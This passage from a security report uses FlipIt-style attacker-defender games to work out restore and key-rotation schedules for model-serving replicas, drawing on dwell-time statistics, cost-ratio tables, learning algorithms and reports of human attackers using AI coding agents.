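The first two steps cut the route between the parts, so the rest can take longer than the hour the intruder needs to return. If the operator can't cut that route, it has to retake everything faster than the intruder can spread.

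### Restoring the fleet at once or in turn

Suppose a service has 40 replicas and each takes half an hour to restore. Restoring them all at once makes the service unavailable for half an hour, while restoring them one at a time takes 20 hours but keeps 39 running at any given time.

For routine restores, the rolling version is nearly as secure as restoring everything at once, provided the operator finishes each round quickly. If an intruder has seized every replica and can read users' data from any of them, and the operator starts a round every 20 days, the takeover lasts 10 days on average when everything is restored at once and 10.8 days when the round takes 20 hours. To deter a blind attacker who needs 10 days of control to make a takeover worthwhile, the operator would have to start a round about every 18 days instead of every 20. Restoring two replicas a day throughout the 20 days would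 be much worse, because the average takeover would last nearly 20 days.

These figures assume that clean replicas stay clean. If the intruder can use the replicas it still controls to retake one clean replica an hour, the operator will finish the 20-hour round with about half the fleet compromised again, and may believe the work is done.

An operator with ten spare replicas can avoid this by building a clean group on them, moving users to it, shutting down ten old replicas and rebuilding those as the next group. After four rounds, or about two hours, all 40 replicas in service are clean, and the service has never lost capacity. An operator without spares could do the same at three quarters of its normal capacity. In either case, the clean replicas must not accept connections, files or keys from the old ones.

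If the operator knows that an intruder is moving between replicas and can't separate the groups, the half-hour outage is the better choice. It lowers the operator's score by about 0.02 days of control, while a failed rolling restore could leave the intruder in place until the next round.

### Intruders who move from part to part

*FlipDyn in Graphs* models an intruder who works through a system step by step. Each part of the system is a point on a graph, connected to the parts a player can reach from it. The players contest one part at a time, and the defender's losses depend on which one. In each step, each player can stay put or pay to shift the contest to a neighbouring part. If only one player moves, that move takes effect. If they choose different neighbours, the contest stays where it is.

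In the simplest graph, the parts form a chain, such as from a replica to the update system and then to the stored weights. The attacker tries to move along the chain while the defender tries to drive the attacker back. The solution works backwards from the last step, so each part's value includes what could happen later.

At the start of the chain, the defender can block an advance. Suppose an advance would gain the attacker 40 days of control and lose the defender as much. An attempt takes effort worth 10 days of control to the attacker, and a block takes effort worth 0.5 days to the defender. In equilibrium, the defender blocks in 1 − 10/40 = 75% of steps, so the attacker gains nothing on average by trying. The attacker tries in 0.5/40 = 1.25% of steps, just often enough to make blocking worthwhile. If an advance gained 10 days or less, the attacker would never try.

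The operator could use this result to decide which links between parts to guard most closely, but the probabilities are hard to apply directly. Both players in the model always know where the contest is, whereas an operator rarely knows how far an intruder has got. The game also ends after a fixed number of steps.

Other models allow for that uncertainty. In *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), the defender assumes the intruder is equally likely to start from any point on a map of attack routes, and makes spot checks at fixed or random intervals. The model minimises the intruder's chance of reaching its target in one round, but ignores the cost of the checks. *Efficient State Estimation of a Networked FlipIt Model* (2025) gives a method for estimating who holds each part of a network. Its estimates were close to the best possible in simulations, but nobody has proved how large its errors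 can be. In *PoolFlip*, either player can check one part at a time and learn who holds it and when it last changed hands, which is more than most real audits would reveal.

FlipThem and its threshold version also assume that holding one part doesn't make the next one easier to take. In practice, it often will. If stealing the first custodian's key takes effort worth 10 days of control, and the second key is on the same machine, stealing both takes barely more effort than stealing one. To deter a blind thief, the operator would then have to rotate both keys on the same day about every 20 days, instead of every 40. An operator who wants the protection of two keys has to keep them on separate machines, under different administrators, with no password that opens both.

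## Estimating move costs and attack rates

Every interval calculated so far depends on numbers that the operator has to guess. The operator can measure the cost of its own restores but has much less evidence about the attacker's move cost, and an error in that estimate does the most damage.

### How much a wrong cost matters

The attacker's move cost, k1, is what a takeover costs the attacker divided by what a day of control is worth to them. If a takeover costs $50,000 and a day of control is worth $5,000, k1 is 10 days, as in the running example. It falls to 0.5 days if better tools cut the cost of a takeover to $2,500, or if the attacker finds a buyer who pays $100,000 for each day of control.

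The table applies the formulas for periodic play to a range of attack costs, with a restore still costing 0.5 days. The last column is for an operator who hasn't noticed the change and goes on restoring every 19 days.

| Attack cost (k1) | Equilibrium benefit | Best announced interval | Benefit from announcing it | Benefit if restores stay 19 days apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.95 | Just under 20 days | 0.975 | 0.97 |
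| 5 days | 0.90 | Just under 10 days | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 2 days | 0.75 | Just under 4 days | 0.875 | 0.20 |
| 1 day | 0.50 | Just under 2 days | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 days | 0 | Just under 1 day | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 days | 0 | 8 days | 0.06 | 0.05 |

When an attack costs no more than a restore, the operator's equilibrium benefit is zero. If both cost 0.5 days of control, the operator can still get a benefit of nearly 0.5 against a blind attacker by announcing daily restores, which deter attacks and use up only half the operator's control. If an attack costs only 0.25 days, deterrence would use up all of it. The operator then does best to restore every 8 days and accept an attack every 2 days, for a benefit of about 0.06.

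The last column shows how fast an outdated schedule fails. When the attack cost halves from 10 days to 5, the operator's benefit drops from 0.97 to 0.34, although restoring twice as often would have kept it at 0.95. A wrong guess about the operator's own cost does much less harm. If a restore costs 1 day instead of the estimated 0.5, the 20-day interval still deters the attacker, and the benefit falls only from 0.975 to 0.95.

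An operator who is unsure about k1 should therefore lean towards a low estimate. Suppose it believes that k1 is either 10 days or 1 day. Restoring at intervals of just under 2 days gives a benefit of 0.75 in both cases, while restoring every 19 days gives 0.97 if k1 is 10 days and 0.14 if it is 1 day. The faster schedule is better on average once the chance that k1 is 1 day exceeds about 27%.

The benefits in the table depend only on the ratio of the two costs, which *BG-FlipIn* calls the attack-defense cost ratio. If both costs fell by a factor of 20, the operator's equilibrium benefit would still be 0.95, but the operator would have to restore every day instead of every 20 days.

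### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Security companies publish yearly figures for dwell time, the time between the start of an intrusion and its discovery. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (Mandiant, 2026) covers attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025. *Sophos Report* (THISDAY, 2026) gives another security company's figure, and *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (SecureWorld, 2026) summarises IBM's yearly study of breaches. *Missed incidents and threat response gaps compromise businesses* (Davison, 2026) reports findings from the security company Kaspersky.

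| Source | Intrusions | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| THISDAY | Sophos's cases | Median 3 days |
| Mandiant | All 2025 investigations | Median 14 days, up from 11 |
| Mandiant | Espionage, and North Korean IT workers | Median 122 days for each |
| SecureWorld | IBM's study | Mean 183 days, then 64 more to contain |
| Mandiant | Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor | Mean 393 days |
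| Davison | Kaspersky's cases | Over three months in 31% of incidents |

The figures differ partly because some intruders want their victims to notice them. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers told the victim. FlipIt's attacker wants to keep control, so the 122 days for espionage is a better guide than the overall median of 14 days. Sophos's figure is low partly because defenders reacted faster, particularly at organisations that pay an outside team to monitor their systems.

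Medians also give little weight to long intrusions, which matter most in the game because the attacker's share of the time is the attack rate multiplied by the mean length of a takeover. If nine takeovers last 14 days each and a tenth takeover lasts 393 days, the median is 14 days but the mean is about 52.

These times apply to takeovers that no scheduled restore would end. Attackers install BRICKSTORM, for example, on network appliances that ordinary security tools don't cover. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that it routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up. If one takeover in ten were of this kind and the operator restored everything else every 20 days, the average takeover would last about 48 days instead of 10.

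Older public data contain little else that an operator could use. Farhang and Grossklags took their discovery times from a database of publicly disclosed breaches up to 2016. Of the 1,795 hacking and malware incidents, only 473 had any timing information beyond the incident date. The database has a field for how long the attacker needed to get in, but every completed entry repeated the incident date, so an operator can't take an attack time from it.

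Only five entries gave an exact time for the theft of data. Four of them also gave an exact discovery time, and in all four the thief got the data before the breach was discovered, taking between two days and two months to do so. Farhang and Grossklags judged the timing data insufficient for robust conclusions and called for a larger effort to collect it.

An operator can at least avoid losing its own evidence. Mandiant warns that organisations that keep logs for the standard 90 days can't find out how a year-long intrusion began. They also can't tell how long the intruder took to get in.

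### Estimating the attack rate from few attacks

Most operators will have found no takeovers, or only one or two. An operator who has found none in 400 days can still set an upper limit on the attack rate, if attacks come at random at a steady average rate. At one attack every 133 days, there would be a 5% chance of no attacks in 400 days, so the operator can treat that as the highest plausible rate. This assumes that the operator inspects old copies before overwriting them and that the inspections catch every takeover. If they catch only half, the highest plausible rate doubles.

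Misjudging the attack rate does little harm, because the best restore interval depends on the square root of the rate. An operator that plans for an attack every 133 days would restore about every 11.5 days. If the true rate is one every 400 days, the operator loses 5.8% of its control to attacks and restores, compared with 5% on the best schedule for that rate.

However, finding no attacks is a poor reason to restore less often, because the schedule may itself be what keeps attackers away.

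The attack rate may not be steady either. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports on data from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. When a flaw in its serving software becomes public, an operator faces a higher attack rate for a while, so it should patch and restore immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled date. Even this may be too late, because Kutscher puts the mean time to exploit at −7 days, meaning that attackers on average began a week before the patch came out.

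### What a restore costs

No one appears to have published figures for the downtime and labour needed to restore a model service. The nearest evidence comes from emergencies. In 58 of the incidents that Farhang and Grossklags examined, containment took 10.5 days on average, and 22% of victims managed it within a day. Containment time in the database is supposed to run from the first compromise, but many victims reported one shorter than their discovery time. Farhang and Grossklags think these victims probably entered only the time they spent recovering.

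A planned restore should take much less, since nobody has to investigate first. An operator can estimate its cost by adding up lost capacity, staff time and the occasional failure. For the service with 40 replicas, the half-hour each one spends offline amounts to 0.02 days of service. Ten hours of staff time at $100 an hour adds 0.01 days if a day of control is worth $100,000. If one restore in a hundred stops the service for a day, that adds another 0.01 days on average.

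These invented figures give a k0 of about 0.04 days, less than a tenth of the 0.5 in the running example. The difference would matter a great deal if the attacker's move cost, k1, became low. With k1 at 0.5 days, an operator with a k0 of 0.5 days gets a benefit of nearly 0.5 by announcing daily restores. With a k0 of 0.04 days, it would get 0.96.

An attacker can also raise the defender's move cost, k0, which FlipIt treats as fixed. Mandiant found ransomware groups deleting backups and taking over the systems victims needed for recovery. If an intruder raised k0 from 0.5 to 5 days, the operator's equilibrium benefit would fall from 0.95 to 0.5. Mandiant recommends a separate recovery environment that can survive the loss of the main system.

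### AI and the cost of attack and defence

Evidence from 2026 indicates that AI is reducing the effort some attacks require. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes four attackers whom the security company CrowdStrike caught using AI coding agents. One of them compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina, with one agent choosing tasks and another carrying them out. After security controls blocked its first attempt on one network, the agent changed tactics within 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that manages logins.

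CrowdStrike concluded that agents like these probably make basic attacks a commodity. It could observe the agents only because all four attackers had left their tools in publicly readable folders, so more careful attackers may work differently.

Sophos described a case in which an intruder used about a dozen agents to write and test code for evading three security products. Compare the Cloud's *Sophos finds AI compressing cyberattack timelines from weeks to days* (2026) reports that the code was ready in days, while a human team would have needed several weeks. If writing such code took 6 of the 10 days of effort in the running example and agents cut that part by 90%, k1 would fall to 4.6 days. To deter a blind attacker, the operator would then have to restore about every 9 days instead of every 20.

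The number of attackers who work this way is less clear. Fierce Network's *IBM* (2026) reports the company's finding that one in four malicious breaches involved AI, mostly through deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware. But Rapid7 reported in October 2026 that people still carried out most of the attacks it tracked, and that attackers had been slow to adopt AI agents.

AI helps defenders too. According to Alston Privacy, IBM found that organisations making extensive use of AI in security identified and contained breaches about 65 days faster than those without it, and paid about $1.93 million less per breach. Some of that gap may exist because organisations that buy such tools also have better security teams.

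These studies don't show which side gains more from AI, because they measure hours, or dollars per breach, while the game is defined by the cost of one takeover and one restore. If AI cut attack costs tenfold and restore costs by half, the operator's equilibrium benefit in the running example would fall from 0.95 to 0.75. If it instead cut attack costs by half and restore costs tenfold, the benefit would rise to 0.99.

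The operator can set a schedule without settling that question. As long as deterrence remains worthwhile, the longest interval that deters a blind attacker is 2k1, regardless of what a restore costs. Evidence that takeover costs are falling is therefore enough reason to shorten the interval, even if restore costs are falling faster.

An operator can track k1 by paying a red team, testers who act as attackers, to break into the service with current AI tools. Their bill gives a rough upper limit on a real intruder's effort, since the intruder may be more skilled or already have the tools. The operator would need to repeat the test as AI models improve, and would still have to guess what a day of control is worth to the intruder.

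### Learning the interval from past attacks

An operator that suffers many attacks could use an algorithm to choose the interval. The method of Zheng and colleagues learns from the attack times discovered at each restore. It starts with a list of candidate intervals, uses the longest for a number of rounds, and calculates what the operator would have lost to the same attacks with each shorter one. It then discards the clearly worse intervals and repeats the process with the longest that remains.

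They judge the method by its regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed interval. Let l(x) be the expected loss over an interval of x days, including the cost of the restore, and let λ* be the lowest loss per day that any fixed interval achieves. After T restores at intervals x1, x2 and so on, the regret is

R = Σ l(xt) − λ* Σ xt.

For example, if a 10-day interval loses 3 units and the best schedule would have lost 0.2 units a day, that interval adds 1 unit of regret.

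Zheng and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than the logarithm of T if the defender chooses from a fixed list of intervals, and no faster than T^(2/3) if the defender can choose any interval within a range. In both cases the average regret per restore shrinks towards zero, so the method eventually does as well as the best periodic schedule.

The simulations tested the method with 19 candidate intervals between 1 and 10 time units. For that list, the theorem guarantees nothing useful until about 75,000 restores, even under the most favourable assumptions. The method did much better in the simulations than the theorem guarantees, and it beat an earlier algorithm that ignored what each attack revealed about other intervals. Even so, it suits a company with thousands of similar accounts better than the operator of one model.

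The basic version assumes that attacking costs nothing, so the attacker always starts again at once. An extension adds a hidden move cost, which makes the attacker skip any interval too short to be worthwhile. The defender then has to try shorter intervals as well until it finds where attacks begin, in effect discovering k1 by experiment. But each test of an interval that is too long may let an intruder in, and a single theft of the weights would cost far more than the operator could save by restoring less often.

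The guarantees don't cover an opponent who adapts, because they require every attack time to come from the same distribution, whatever the defender does. An intruder who knew about the algorithm could attack slowly for a year, until the operator had settled on long intervals, and then start breaking in within hours.

### Learning by playing the game

Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. *QFlip*, an early attempt from 2019, either moves or waits at each time step and keeps a table of how well each choice has worked in each situation. It starts with no information about its opponent's schedule, but each move reveals when the opponent last moved.

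If *QFlip* ignores future rewards when valuing a move, it provably learns the best reply to a periodic opponent, which is to move immediately after the opponent does. In one simulation, the opponent moved every 50 steps and each of *QFlip*'s moves cost 25. The best possible benefit was 0.48, and *QFlip*'s fastest configuration came close to it within 8,000 steps, or about 160 of the opponent's moves. Against exponential opponents, *QFlip* sometimes needed millions of steps.

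An attacker is more likely than a defender to have the information *QFlip* needs, so the result is mainly a warning that an attacker can learn a fixed schedule. The tests covered only opponents whose schedules didn't depend on *QFlip*'s moves. Its designers expected that it could also play against adaptive opponents but didn't test this.

*PoolFlip* trains the defender before the contest, in simulated games of 100 steps. Holding the resource earned the defender 1 point per step, checking it cost 1 point and retaking it cost 2. The attacker's costs were the same. The defender practised against five simple attackers. Three followed fixed or random rules, and the other two checked the resource and retook it after losing it.

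The designers compared several ways of choosing the next practice opponent. They then tested the trained defenders against seven new variants of the same attackers. These variants moved at different intervals or in longer bursts.

| How the defender trained | Average score, practice attackers | Average time in control, practice attackers | Average score, new variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against one attacker after another | 23.2 | – | 14.2 |
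| Against all five equally often | 25.8 | 60.5% | 27.2 |
| More often against attackers that kept it below 50% control | 31.1 | 76.3% | 32.3 |
| More often against attackers that kept it below 70% control | 27.4 | 81.1% | 20.1 |

Defenders trained separately against each attacker averaged 40 points, more than generalists trained against all five. Aiming for 70% control increased the defender's time in control but made it worse at handling new variants. Even the best generalist scored only 4.2 against an attacker that moved in longer bursts than those it had faced in training.

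When retaking the resource cost 20 times as much as checking it, the best of the simple defenders checked at every step and retook the resource as soon as it lost control. Copies of the learning program found the same strategy when they trained against each other. They ended in a stalemate, and their scores against the simple attackers fell.

The trained defender can cope with some attackers it hasn't met, including ones that react by a fixed rule. Nobody has shown that it would withstand an attacker who studied its behavior and trained specifically to beat it, and its designers leave guarantees of reaching an equilibrium to future work. An operator would also have to supply the simulated attackers and their costs, so the result would still depend partly on the operator's guesses about real intruders.

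Experiments with people have the same gap. Players in Nochenson and Grossklags's experiment improved with practice, but their computer opponent never responded to what they did. *QFlip* cites several other studies in which people defended against automated attackers, again with periodic moves. A real intruder can change plans, and a security team may wait months to learn whether a decision was right. Success in 20-second rounds with a score at the end is therefore weak evidence that the team would learn a good schedule on the job.

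### Attackers who ignore cost

Some attackers seem indifferent to cost only because control is worth so much to them. If an intelligence service gains the equivalent of $1 million a day from a takeover that costs $100,000, k1 is 0.1 days. The operator would have to restore every 4.8 hours to deter the service even if it were blind, which is impossible if each restore uses half a day of control. Other attackers may not weigh costs at all. *BG-FlipIn* leaves out insiders who want revenge, on the grounds that revenge is irrational and hard to model with game theory.

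A schedule can still limit how long such attackers stay in control. Zheng and colleagues' basic model, in which attacking costs nothing, can be used to work out by how much. Suppose attack times are exponentially distributed with a mean of a days, and the defender's loss is simply the time it is out of control plus the cost of its restores. The best interval x then solves

1 − (1 + x/a)e^(−x/a) = k0/a,

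and the defender's benefit is e^(−x/a).

| Average attack time | Cost of a restore | Best interval | Operator's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 days | 0.5 days | Never restore | 0 |
| 5 days | 0.5 days | 2.7 days | 0.59 |
| 50 days | 0.5 days | 7.4 days | 0.86 |
| 5 days | 0.05 days | 18 hours | 0.86 |
| 50 days | 0.05 days | 2.3 days | 0.96 |

Making attacks ten times slower raises the operator's benefit exactly as much as cutting the move cost of a restore to a tenth. The operator may find it easier to cut the move cost, since it controls its own restore process, while a single unknown flaw can let an intruder back in within minutes. If attacks take no longer than a restore's move cost, measured in time, restoring is not worthwhile at any interval, and the operator has to slow the attacker down or reduce what an intruder can do with the service.

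Careless employees don't respond to the attacker's costs either. In *BG-FlipIn*, an inadvertent insider, such as someone who clicks on a phishing link, leaks a share of whatever the defender holds without knowing about the contest. If that share is 10% in the running example, the operator's benefit falls from 0.95 to 0.85 when neither side changes its rate of play. Restoring more often won't recover the difference, because the leak continues while the operator is in control. Limiting what each employee can reach would reduce the leak.
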